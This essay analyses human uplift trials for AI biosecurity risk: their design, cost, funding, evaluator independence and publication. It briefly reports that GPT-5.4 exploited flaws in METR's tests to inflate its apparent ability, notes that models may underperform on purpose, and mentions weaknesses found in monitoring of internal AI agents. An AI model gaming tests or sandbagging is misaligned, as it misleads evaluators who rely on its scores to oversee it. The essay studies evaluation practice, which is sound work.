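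Training the participants would bring a study closer to that answer, and the results from Zhang and colleagues suggest what to teach. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and only 12% chose finding errors. But in the researchers' automated analysis of the written answers, those written with AI corrected major errors more often, while the rate of independent explanation did not change significantly. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to do better. Future participants could therefore practise having models check their work, and learn when to trust a model's answer over their own.

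AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, pose a more basic challenge to human trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and automating laboratory work. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, some systems can independently handle parts of research, such as designing experiments, that used to take teams of experts weeks or months. In OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed improvements to a standard method of copying DNA and revised them over several rounds of laboratory experiments.

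If an agent can do the planning alone, a trial in which novices plan with AI may mostly measure how much the novices hold the AI back. Researchers can test agents without recruiting participants, so it makes sense to do that for computer work and save human trials for steps that still need hands or physical judgement. This would reduce the number of human trials but not make them unnecessary, because the Active Site trial showed that people can struggle in a laboratory even with models that beat experts on written tests. Fewer steps may need people as laboratories become more automated. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because someone could combine a model with tools that automate laboratory work.

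### When safeguards are already in place

A trial can improve a decision only if some possible result would change it. Developers now often apply safeguards before they have proof of danger. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the protections it reserves for models with high biological capability, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. If a company will switch on its filters whatever a trial finds, it might do better to use the time and staff to improve the filters.

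Righetti accepts much of this argument. Recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts work only after a trial reveals danger will be too late. He wants companies to build safeguards early and improve them through testing and customer feedback. But he treats when to start developing safeguards and when they must work reliably as separate questions, and a precautionary policy settles only the first.

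The second question matters because a safeguard can be in place without stopping many people. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues got what they wanted from public models despite the safeguards. A weak filter may be acceptable while models add little to what a novice can do. Once the uplift is large, the company has to stop people who repeatedly try to get around the filter, and it has to protect the model from theft. Both are expensive, and stricter filters also inconvenience more of the honest users.

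Even an accurate filter can block many harmless requests for each dangerous one. Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations about biology is malicious, and that a filter catches every malicious conversation but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It will block about 1,000 legitimate conversations for each malicious one. Some of the people blocked will be working on vaccines or diagnostic tests, and, as Righetti points out, such errors will matter more as models become more useful to scientists. A trial that ruled out any large uplift would give a company grounds to relax its filter. Without such evidence, a filter meant to be temporary could easily become permanent.

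Some possible safeguards would be even harder on honest users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal may prompt determined users to look elsewhere, while a plausible but wrong answer could lead them to pursue an approach that doesn't work. Deliberately wrong answers would be a serious problem for scientists who asked for legitimate reasons and could not spot the errors. A company would need strong evidence of uplift before considering such a measure.

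Trials have also changed decisions, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025. The argument from precaution has become stronger since then, because CB-1 protections are now the default and another trial with novices would probably not change how Anthropic treats its most capable model. A trial could still help a company decide whether a smaller model needs the filters, or whether a stronger one needs the next level of protection. It could matter most before an open-weight release, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

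Before paying for a trial, a company or government could write down what it would do after each plausible result. It might decide, for example, to give verified researchers more access if the trial rules out a doubling of the success rate, and to delay an open-weight release if the rate rises fivefold. If every result would lead to the same action, it should spend the money on something else.

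## What more studies would cost and who could pay

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. In his essay for METR, Righetti compares this with the cost of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. He concludes that cost is less of a barrier to human trials than people assume.

Developers can run an existing benchmark on each new model for very little money, a large advantage that the comparison leaves out. If companies score 20 models on the Virology Capabilities Test, the cost of creating it comes to $20,000 per model, whereas repeating a trial means recruiting and paying new participants. Righetti replies that most benchmarks can rule out danger for only a few months, so the costs of benchmarks and trials per year of useful life are closer than they look.

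The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours in total, so the full cost of the trial was about $84 per participant-hour. Two such trials a year, as Righetti proposes, would cost $3.8 million, or about $0.63 million per company if six companies split it equally.

A second trial might be cheaper, because the team could reuse its tasks and some of its equipment. But the true cost of the first may have been higher than $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues thank staff at SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins University and six AI companies for help with the study. If those organisations gave their time for free, a programme with two trials a year could not count on getting the same help without paying for it.

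### What another group of participants costs

Some costs of a trial are the same however many people take part, such as designing the tasks, getting ethics approval and writing the analysis plan. Others rise with each participant, such as pay, laboratory materials and tests on the samples. In the simplest model, the total cost is

C = F + v × n

where F is the fixed cost, v is the cost of each participant and n is the number of participants. Righetti says that most costs are fixed but gives no breakdown. The table therefore shows three possible values for the fixed share of Active Site's $1.9 million.

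| Fixed share | Each extra participant | Extra group of 75 | Separate groups for six companies (525 people) | Two groups of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,400 | $0.93 million | $6.5 million | $8.7 million |
| Half | $6,200 | $0.47 million | $4.2 million | $5.3 million |
| Four-fifths | $2,500 | $0.19 million | $2.8 million | $3.3 million |

The trial with 525 people has six groups of 75, each using one company's models, and one control group of 75. The trial with two groups of 350 is large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate Active Site found among participants without AI. Actual costs would rise in steps, because each laboratory has a limited number of workstations. Active Site already ran a morning and an afternoon shift, so another 75 people might have required a third shift or a second laboratory.

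Estimating each model's uplift separately requires a different group of participants for each model, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought this was not always realistic. But if Righetti is right that most costs are fixed, each extra group costs less than about $0.5 million.

Running one trial with a shared control group, instead of six separate trials of Active Site's size, would cut the cost from $11.4 million to at most $6.5 million and still give each company its own estimate.

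Recruiting experts would make a trial more expensive. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. If a biologist charged $150 an hour, following Active Site's schedule would cost about $22,000 per person in fees alone, or $3.3 million for 150 people. A four-day study would cost about $4,800 per person. Expert trials will therefore probably have to be short or small, even if a longer one would be more realistic.

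### Whether skilled staff are scarcer than money

Righetti considers talent a bigger barrier than money, since the Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues support him. The team found researchers partly by asking interviewees to suggest others, and in later rounds the people suggested were often already on the list. Ten of the 16 interviewees had worked on only one uplift study, so not many people have had a chance to learn from their first attempt. Righetti has also seen the problem as a funder, having worked at Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving) when it wrote a call for proposals on AI evaluation.

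Other evidence suggests that money is scarce too. The AI Safety Fund, which pools money from AI companies and philanthropists, chose its latest 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, and few may have involved human participants. But the 11 grantees shared just over $5 million, an average of about $0.45 million each. That is roughly a quarter of what the Active Site trial cost, so a capable team could win an average grant and still be unable to run a large trial.

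More money could also reduce the shortage of staff. People who run clinical trials already have many of the necessary skills, and Paskov and colleagues think uplift research makes far too little use of medicine, psychology and economics. An experienced trial manager is unlikely to leave a hospital for one eight-week study but might leave for a five-year post. Employing four people for five years would cost $5 million if each cost $250,000 a year, including overheads. Righetti's claim is right about single grants, because another $2 million would not quickly produce another experienced team, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that funding is adequate.

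### Why companies spend too little on shared methods

A company has good reason to pay for a trial of its own model, because the result helps it decide whether to release the model. It has less reason to pay for methods that its competitors can use for free. Suppose a set of well-tested tasks costs $1 million to develop and saves each of six companies $400,000. Together the companies save $2.4 million, but a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $600,000. Even a company that would save more than $1 million would prefer to wait for a rival to pay.

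Research teams keep reinventing existing methods, Paskov and colleagues observe. They think public and philanthropic funders are especially well placed to pay for work that no single organisation has an incentive to do.

Companies have already overcome this problem for a benchmark. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the frontier developers have cited the group's benchmarks and evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks for major releases. But a benchmark is easier to share than a trial, because each company can run it privately and when it chooses.

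### Shared tasks and control groups

The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed libraries of standard tasks, which a consortium could build so that no single organisation bears the full cost. They expected "huge economies of scale". Before a study begins, its designers could ask specialists and decision makers how well each task represents the real danger and what they would conclude from different results.

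Active Site's experience shows what such a library could save. On the second day, the team had to add an easier pass mark for measuring liquids because so few participants met the original one. It also cut the required amount of DNA to a fifth because it had asked for more than its purification kits were designed to produce. It had planned for 58.5% of the control group to complete the DNA task, but only 18% did. A new team using the same tasks would start with tested pass marks and a realistic baseline. Active Site has already published its analysis plan and code, which could go into the library.

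The main weakness of a shared library is that its tasks become less useful as they become known. Developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and participants could find solutions online. The library would therefore need money every year to create new versions of its tasks and keep some of them private. Teams that all relied on the library could also miss the same problems, which is a reason for funders to keep paying for some studies that use tasks from outside it.

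The interviewees also wanted standard rules for control groups. Active Site let its control participants read online forums but not post questions, and blocked email and messaging. If another team allowed questions, its control group would probably perform better, so it would measure less uplift. Teams could compare their results more easily if they used the same tasks and rules.

They might also reuse an earlier control group. In a trial with two groups of 75, this would save about $0.47 million if half of Active Site's costs were fixed. But participants' skills and the tools available to them change over time, so the old group could give a misleading baseline. One compromise would be to recruit a small new control group and expand it if its results differed clearly from the old group's.

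Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested two other ways to save money. Companies often release a product to some users before others. If chance or technical limits decide who gets it first, researchers can compare the two groups at little cost. This could work for ordinary office or scientific tasks but not for weapons, because researchers cannot wait to see which users succeed in building one. Researchers could also have AI agents try a study's tasks before people do. Agents might find unclear instructions, but they would not have discovered that novices struggle with a pipette.

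### Comparing the sources of money

A developer's own budget is the quickest source of funding because the company does not have to apply to anyone, and it can pay for exactly the trial it needs. But if six companies work separately, each pays the fixed costs, and outsiders may learn little from their methods.

The AI Safety Fund is the main example of pooled industry money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million since October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. $10 million would have covered about five trials like Active Site's, or two and a half years of Righetti's programme, if the fund had paid for nothing else.

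The AI Safety Fund invited uplift studies on whether models could help someone obtain dangerous pathogens in its *AISF Biosecurity RFP*. Two of its latest 11 grants went to projects that compare human performance with and without AI or measure human uplift. Morgan State University is studying cybersecurity operations, and the company Nemesys Insights is combining a benchmark with an uplift study on "ICS", which probably means industrial control systems.

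But the fund has been slow to award grants. Its last call closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, and the Forum announced the grantees that December. The fund's first administrator, the Meridian Institute, said in June that it was closing, which may explain some of the delay. The Forum now manages the fund directly and is keeping the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems, so a standing trial team would not be a good fit.

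Philanthropists can make larger grants. In its 2025 call for evaluation research, Open Philanthropy expected to give between $0.2 million and $5 million per project over six months to two years, with a higher bar for profit-making companies. Two trials a year would cost $7.6 million over two years, which is more than the top of that range. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still lists the work it wanted, including standards for uplift studies and "policy and/or planning work toward" trials with novices. This suggests that it was more interested in preparing trials than in running them.

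Hong and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as funders of the Active Site trial but do not report how much each gave.

The calls in the table come closest to this work, but none seems to have been open in early October 2026. The details of the Schmidt Sciences calls and the governance call come from Granted AI, a grant-listing site. It published *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) and *Schmidt Sciences Opens $1M+ Grants for Trustworthy AI Research* (Cummings, 2026), along with its own descriptions of the multi-agent and governance calls.

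| Call | Size of grants | What it covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | About $0.45 million on average | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents | January 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, evaluation | $0.2–5 million | Benchmarks for AI agents, evaluation science, outside access | April 2025, possibly extended |
| Coefficient Giving, governance | Not given | Research, training and general support | January 2026, more calls likely |
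| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | Technical research, not policy analysis | 17 May 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, multi-agent safety | Up to $1 million | Safety of systems with several AI agents | 8 August 2026 |

None of these calls was mainly for human uplift studies. A team that wanted to run such a study in 2026 would have had to present it as something else or approach a funder directly.

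Public funding could be steadier. Righetti suggests that government institutes could run trials themselves, and the UK's AISI has already paid RAND to run one on cyberattacks. A government can pay for work that benefits the whole industry without waiting for the companies to agree. But taxpayers would then pay a cost created by commercial products, and the programme would compete with other spending every year.

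A levy would make the companies pay while leaving a public body in charge of the money. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly collects fees from drug companies to help cover the cost of reviewing their products. A flat levy would be hard on small developers, so a government could base it on revenue. If the levy had to raise $3.8 million, a company with half of the industry's revenue would pay $1.9 million, and one with 2% would pay $76,000. However, a levy needs legislation and may not reach foreign companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

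Without a levy, companies could leave the pool. If two of the six left, each remaining company's annual share would rise from $0.63 million to $0.95 million, which would give the others a reason to leave too. A charge in two parts would make staying more attractive. All six companies would share the fixed costs and the control group, and each would pay for the group that used its own models. If half of Active Site's costs were fixed, each company would pay about $0.24 million towards the shared part and about $0.47 million for its own group. For a total of about $0.7 million, it would get an estimate for its own models that would cost about $1.9 million to produce alone. This seems the best voluntary arrangement, because a company that left would lose a discounted estimate that it wants.

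### Conditions and fast grants

Vaccaro and colleagues want preregistration, data deposit and fast small grants. They also want funders to set up dedicated programmes for uplift methods, for checking proxy tasks and for following the same users as models improve, and to help pay for meeting the conditions.

Preregistration costs little, and a funder can enforce it by withholding part of the money until researchers register their plan. The rule has to let researchers change the plan if they record the date and reason, or it could force them to use an unsuitable test. Active Site replaced its registered statistical test because too few participants had succeeded for it to be reliable. It did so before the analysts knew who had used AI, so the change did not weaken the result.

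Depositing data is more expensive. Active Site collected laboratory notebooks, transcripts of conversations with models and logs of computer use. Participants have to agree at the start to the sharing of such material, and someone has to remove personal details and check for dangerous information before it is shared. Setting aside 5% of the budget would provide about $95,000 in a trial the size of Active Site's. This is probably worth the money, because SecureBio and RAND's later study of the transcripts changed the explanation of why so many novices failed at the DNA task.

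More fundamentally, grant conditions apply only to people who need grants. Developers paid for most of the public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, and a grant funder cannot set rules for those. A pooled fund's rules could cover them if its member companies agreed to follow the same rules in their own studies.

Fast small grants are useful for work that does not need many new participants. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) records that SecureBio received $18,550 in March 2025 to build an online display of models' scores on biology tests. A similar sum could pay someone to reanalyse old transcripts or try a new model on a task that earlier models failed. In a neighbouring field, according to Granted AI, the Corrigibility Research Fund offers $5,000 to $35,000 for work on keeping AI systems open to correction, and people apply with a single email.

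But $35,000 would pay for only about six more participants in a laboratory trial at $6,200 each. Larger grants take longer to arrange. Coefficient Giving aimed to answer a first expression of interest within two or three weeks and a full proposal within another three weeks. Only then did it begin to investigate the grant. After that investigation, a new team would still have to find a laboratory and get ethics approval.

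A funder could save more time on a laboratory trial by paying an existing team to keep a laboratory, an approved protocol and a list of willing participants ready, and by agreeing beforehand which benchmark result would release the rest of the money. The team could then start recruiting within days of a worrying result. The funder would have to pay for this even in years when no model triggered a trial, but the team could use that time to test new tasks and train staff.

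## Whether paid evaluators can be independent, and the access they need

An outside team that wants to test an unreleased model on people needs the developer's permission, usually its technical help, and often its money. The developer may prefer a reassuring result, because an alarming one could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. It can act on that preference by, for example, giving the next contract to a more agreeable team, without asking anyone to falsify data. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions related concerns among researchers that companies influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information.

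Evaluators can operate without developers' money. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for 37 trials at Active Site's cost per trial, although METR plans to spend it on other work, such as studying autonomous AI.

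METR accepts free use of companies' models. If a company withdrew this access, METR could pay to use its public models, but no amount of donor funding would let an evaluator test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

### Funding, design, analysis and publication

An evaluator is financially independent to the extent that a developer cannot punish it for an unwelcome result. A team with one corporate client could lose its whole income, while a team with six equal corporate funders would lose a sixth if one left. Pooled funding does not remove interests that the companies share, though, such as avoiding stricter regulation.

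Independence in design depends on who chooses the risk, the task, the participants, the time limit and the pass mark. AISI considers the freedom to choose which risks to test part of what makes outside evaluators legitimate. A developer can probably influence a result most easily through the design. If the task is so hard that everyone fails, the trial will find no uplift from any model, however honestly the team collects the data.

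Independence in analysis means nobody with an interest in the result can choose the outcome measure or the statistical test after seeing the data. Preregistration and blinding achieve this fairly well.

They do nothing about publication. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success, and ten companies each pay for a trial like Active Site's, which had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. About four trials would find significant uplift and about six would not. If each company can block publication of its own trial, readers may see only the six reassuring results, even though all ten teams did honest work.

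### The Active Site trial as a test case

The Active Site trial had three funders with different interests. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and the three companies whose models participants used are all members. Sentinel Bio funds biosecurity work, so an alarming result might strengthen the case for that work. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is a general philanthropic funder.

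An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Of the ten members Hong and colleagues name, one represented the Frontier Model Forum and one represented Sentinel Bio. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how the team ran the trial. Hong and colleagues thank 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations, and declare no competing interests.

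| Aspect | Possible influence | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | An industry body was one of three funders | Two funders from outside the industry |
| Design | Funders and company staff gave advice | Funders had no authority; an ethics board approved the protocol |
| Analysis | No obvious route | Preregistration, blinding, public code |
| Publication | Two funders had seats on the board that authorised it | Eight other board members |

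The analysis was the best protected of the four. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with a program that drew on a public source of random numbers, using times the team had registered in advance, so anyone can check that nobody repeated the draw to get a more convenient split. The team also wrote its main analysis code before learning who had used AI, and the published version comes with instructions for reproducing the results. A funder would have found it very hard to distort the main result at this stage.

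An outside committee of three people, who did not know which group each participant was in, decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a supporting analysis. They did not judge the laboratory samples. Their decisions still mattered, because that analysis produced the trial's only statistically significant difference in success rates, which was for cell culture.

One adjudicator is also among the SecureBio staff whom Hong and colleagues thank for help with the trial. Hong co-wrote the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, and Paskov helped design Hong's trial. These connections show how few people are available to check one another's work, though none of them ties the trial to a developer.

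The design is harder to judge from outside. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a suspicious reader might ask whether company advisers had encouraged the team to make the tasks too hard. The evidence points to an honest misjudgement, because the team's pilot work had suggested much higher success rates and outside forecasters also overestimated them. Participants could also use the strongest models from three companies with the safety classifiers off, which a team hoping to find no uplift would probably not have allowed.

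Readers could settle such questions more easily if they knew what each adviser had proposed. Hong and colleagues thank company staff for help with design and operations together. Some operational help is unavoidable, because only a company can switch off its own classifiers, but advice on the difficulty of a task gives a company much more influence over the result. Future teams could publish a short list of the suggestions they received from funders and developers, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

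The arrangement for publication is the weakest part. A board like this is useful because someone has to check whether a paper would help an attacker. But the trial's main result was reassuring, so its publication does not show whether the board would have allowed an alarming one to be published. Hong and colleagues do not describe how the board reached its decision. A simple improvement would be to let funders' representatives advise on the design but exclude them from the decision to publish.

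### The access a human study needs

Outside trials of dangerous abilities, like developers' own, usually need a model without safety classifiers because refusals would hide what the model can do. Evaluators can also test how well the public product is protected by adding a group that uses it with the safeguards on.

Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving dozens of strangers an unfiltered model. Active Site limited the risk by letting participants use the models only during sessions, on laptops and phones that it supplied. This also helped enforce the trial's rules, because participants could not continue their research at home on the same equipment.

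A team also needs to control which version of the model participants use, because the company can change the model, its filters, the hidden instructions that guide it or the tools connected to it during the study. A change is more likely in a longer study. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems in human uplift studies and classify only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in older trials.

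Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it, so U is 3. After half of the attempts, the company tightens its filter so much that people with the model do no better than the control group in the remaining attempts. The overall success rate with AI will be 20% and U will be 2. A team that did not know about the change would report 2 as the model's uplift.

The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want companies to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model throughout a study and to label both the model and its settings. A company could provide this version through a secure research system without releasing it to the public. A research team may still add newer models during a trial, as Active Site did, because attackers would use them too. The team should make that choice itself and record the date.

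A company that cannot keep everything fixed should at least tell the team about changes, so that the team can compare results from before and after. The team can partly check whether the company is keeping its promise by asking the model the same harmless questions every day. A sudden change in the answers or in the number of refusals would give the team reason to ask the company what had happened.

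Usage logs help researchers explain a trial's result by showing who used the model, what they asked and whether anyone in the control group broke the rules. Researchers can collect much of this themselves, as Active Site did with commercial monitoring software. In its exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for help with the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

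The company's records can show details that participants never see, such as which model version answered a question and whether a filter changed the reply. The contract should let the evaluators keep these records and share them with other researchers under suitable security.

The contract should settle publication rights before the study starts, while neither side knows the result. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can secure these rights, but the researchers warn that this depends on bargaining power. A small non-profit that needs access to the company's next model has little. A pooled fund would have more, because it could agree standard terms with all its member companies and apply them to every grant.

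The rights should cover methods as well as results. Another interviewee complained that readers of company reports often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a whole project. Some details must stay secret, but disclosing the time limit is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

In return, developers can ask evaluators to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and who made it, and they refer to it by a code name. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A university laboratory or a new non-profit would probably be easier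 to attack, so funders should budget for security in any trial that uses an unreleased model.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on how to test its models and report the results. It is mostly about the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and other software that surround a model during a task. The harness can determine whether a model finishes a long task, so OpenAI wants evaluators to describe it and to explain what claim their test supports. OpenAI recommends using the strongest realistic harness to test the most a model can do, and keeping conditions equal when comparing several models.

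OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for problems that distort scores. A model may refuse to answer, may have seen the questions during training, may do badly on purpose or may exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR found that GPT-5.4 exploited flaws in its tests. The model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted successes gained by exploiting the test.

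Much of this advice would also improve human studies. The participants' interface is part of the harness, and people with only a plain chat window may achieve less than people whose model can run software and check its own work. A trial using a plain chat window could support a claim about ordinary users, but not about the most an attacker could achieve. Reports of human trials should also include the model's refusal rate.

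OpenAI's offers of access are less relevant to human trials. It advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, read records of its models' reasoning. It also asks those who test its models' abilities to include a run with Codex, its own software for AI agents. That should make it harder to underestimate a model. It could also raise scores, which a company may welcome in coding but dislike in tests related to biological weapons.

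The guidance helps with the technical quality of an evaluation, but it does not mention trials with human participants. It also omits how evaluators are paid and whether they have the right to publish, which decide whether they are independent.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and proposed, as a first step, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to taking this step, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

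Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

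Anthropic also described three levels of access for outside evaluators. The table combines details from Infobae and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

| Level | Named evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | None | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest | METR | Close to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |

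METR's terms give it strong publication rights. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories that the two defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic also expects such evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

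The obvious objection is that the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as models become more capable. He seems right about a full audit, but six people can examine one important decision closely if they can choose which one.

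By 5 November, METR had published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It had reviewed earlier risk reports before it had an embedded team, so the new reviews alone do not show what the extra access has added.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent team by then. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. The access was useful, but METR does not present the visit as part of OpenAI's promise.

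None of these arrangements appears to cover human uplift studies. METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of their models, and the reviews it has published since October are not about weapons. SecureBio, the named evaluator with the most experience in biological uplift, is on the lowest level and needs permission to publish. Anthropic may have put it there because biological findings can be dangerous, but METR's contract already covers sensitive material. Anthropic could give SecureBio similar terms and add dangerous biological details to the categories it may remove.

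METR's team might still improve human studies indirectly. Its access is close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, so it could check facts that Anthropic has left out of its system cards, such as the number of people in the trial of Claude Opus 4.5. It could also compare the published account of a trial with the internal one. These checks would make the company's own trials easier to trust, though they would not replace an independent trial.

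A team running a human trial could also copy the publication terms of METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. A company could still make an unwelcome conclusion look unsupported by withholding the evidence behind it.

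The other method deals with changes made after a company has commented on a draft. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the process and the differences, so readers could see how its judgement had changed. A team that shows its draft to a developer could do the same with almost no extra work.

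### What has worked in other industries

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank has no legal power to send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and set up the arrangement voluntarily. The Decoder reports that in June Amodei called for a law requiring outside testing, including for biological weapons.

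Financial auditors are a closer comparison, because the company under audit pays them. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. An AI developer could voluntarily follow the second rule by letting independent board members choose the evaluator.

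Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians rechecked some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

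A pooled fund for human uplift studies could adopt most of this system. The companies would pay into the fund, which would choose the team for each trial and pay it the same amount whatever it found. A second team could regrade a random tenth of the written plans or retest some of the laboratory samples. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because only a few teams can run a large trial.

Drug companies pay for most large trials of their own products, so medicine faces the same conflict of interest. US law requires them to register most of these trials and post the results, and the Food and Drug Administration can inspect trial sites and analyse the data itself. Developers and evaluators could register their studies publicly without a new law, by announcing each human study when it begins and saying when they will publish at least a summary of the results.

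## What to publish and what to keep confidential

A company that promises to publish a summary of every human uplift study still has to decide how much detail to include.

The argument for secrecy starts with information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A full report of a biological trial could show which steps towards a weapon are hardest, which of them a model makes easier, and which questions produced useful answers. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns of attention hazards. Even a report without instructions can alert people to a kind of misuse they had not considered. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company can later release something it has withheld.

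A report might also reveal a company's trade secrets, such as how it gets the best performance out of its model, what data it used for training, or what an unreleased product can do.

The main argument for openness is that people make mistakes. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors even in fields that require researchers to share their data and code. Other researchers can find such errors only if they can see the work. Openness also lets them copy successful methods and compare models. Another argument is that some companies have hidden bad results on purpose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

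Security and commercial reasons justify different restrictions. The company can still let security-cleared officials see details that would help an attacker, and let an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement see details that would help a competitor. Neither reason justifies hiding the number of participants.

### What outsiders can see now

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in the summer of 2025, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect the other three to be published, because of proprietary or security concerns.

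The true share of unpublished studies is probably higher than three in 16. The team started from published studies and then asked interviewees to suggest other people, which can easily miss studies that nobody is allowed to mention. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although companies have the most commercial reasons for secrecy.

Published studies often leave out basic facts too, a complaint one of the 16 interviewees made about company reports. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of them without a sample size, though Anthropic has published one of the missing figures. The sample size for its virus trial of Claude Opus 4.5 is still missing, although it would not help an attacker.

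### Which parts of a study are dangerous

Researchers should nearly always publish the basic facts of a study, because anyone who relies on the result needs them. These are the headline effect, the number and background of the participants, the time they had, and what the control group could use. Most of these facts are useless to an attacker. The headline effect is more sensitive, because attackers could take a large one as a sign that a model is worth trying, and could use a comparison of several models to choose one. But they could learn much of this by using the models themselves, and the public versions usually have safeguards that researchers switch off for a trial. The main exception is a study that exposes a weakness in a model people can already use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing details of such a weakness more widely only after the company has fixed it, or after a set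 period such as 12 months.

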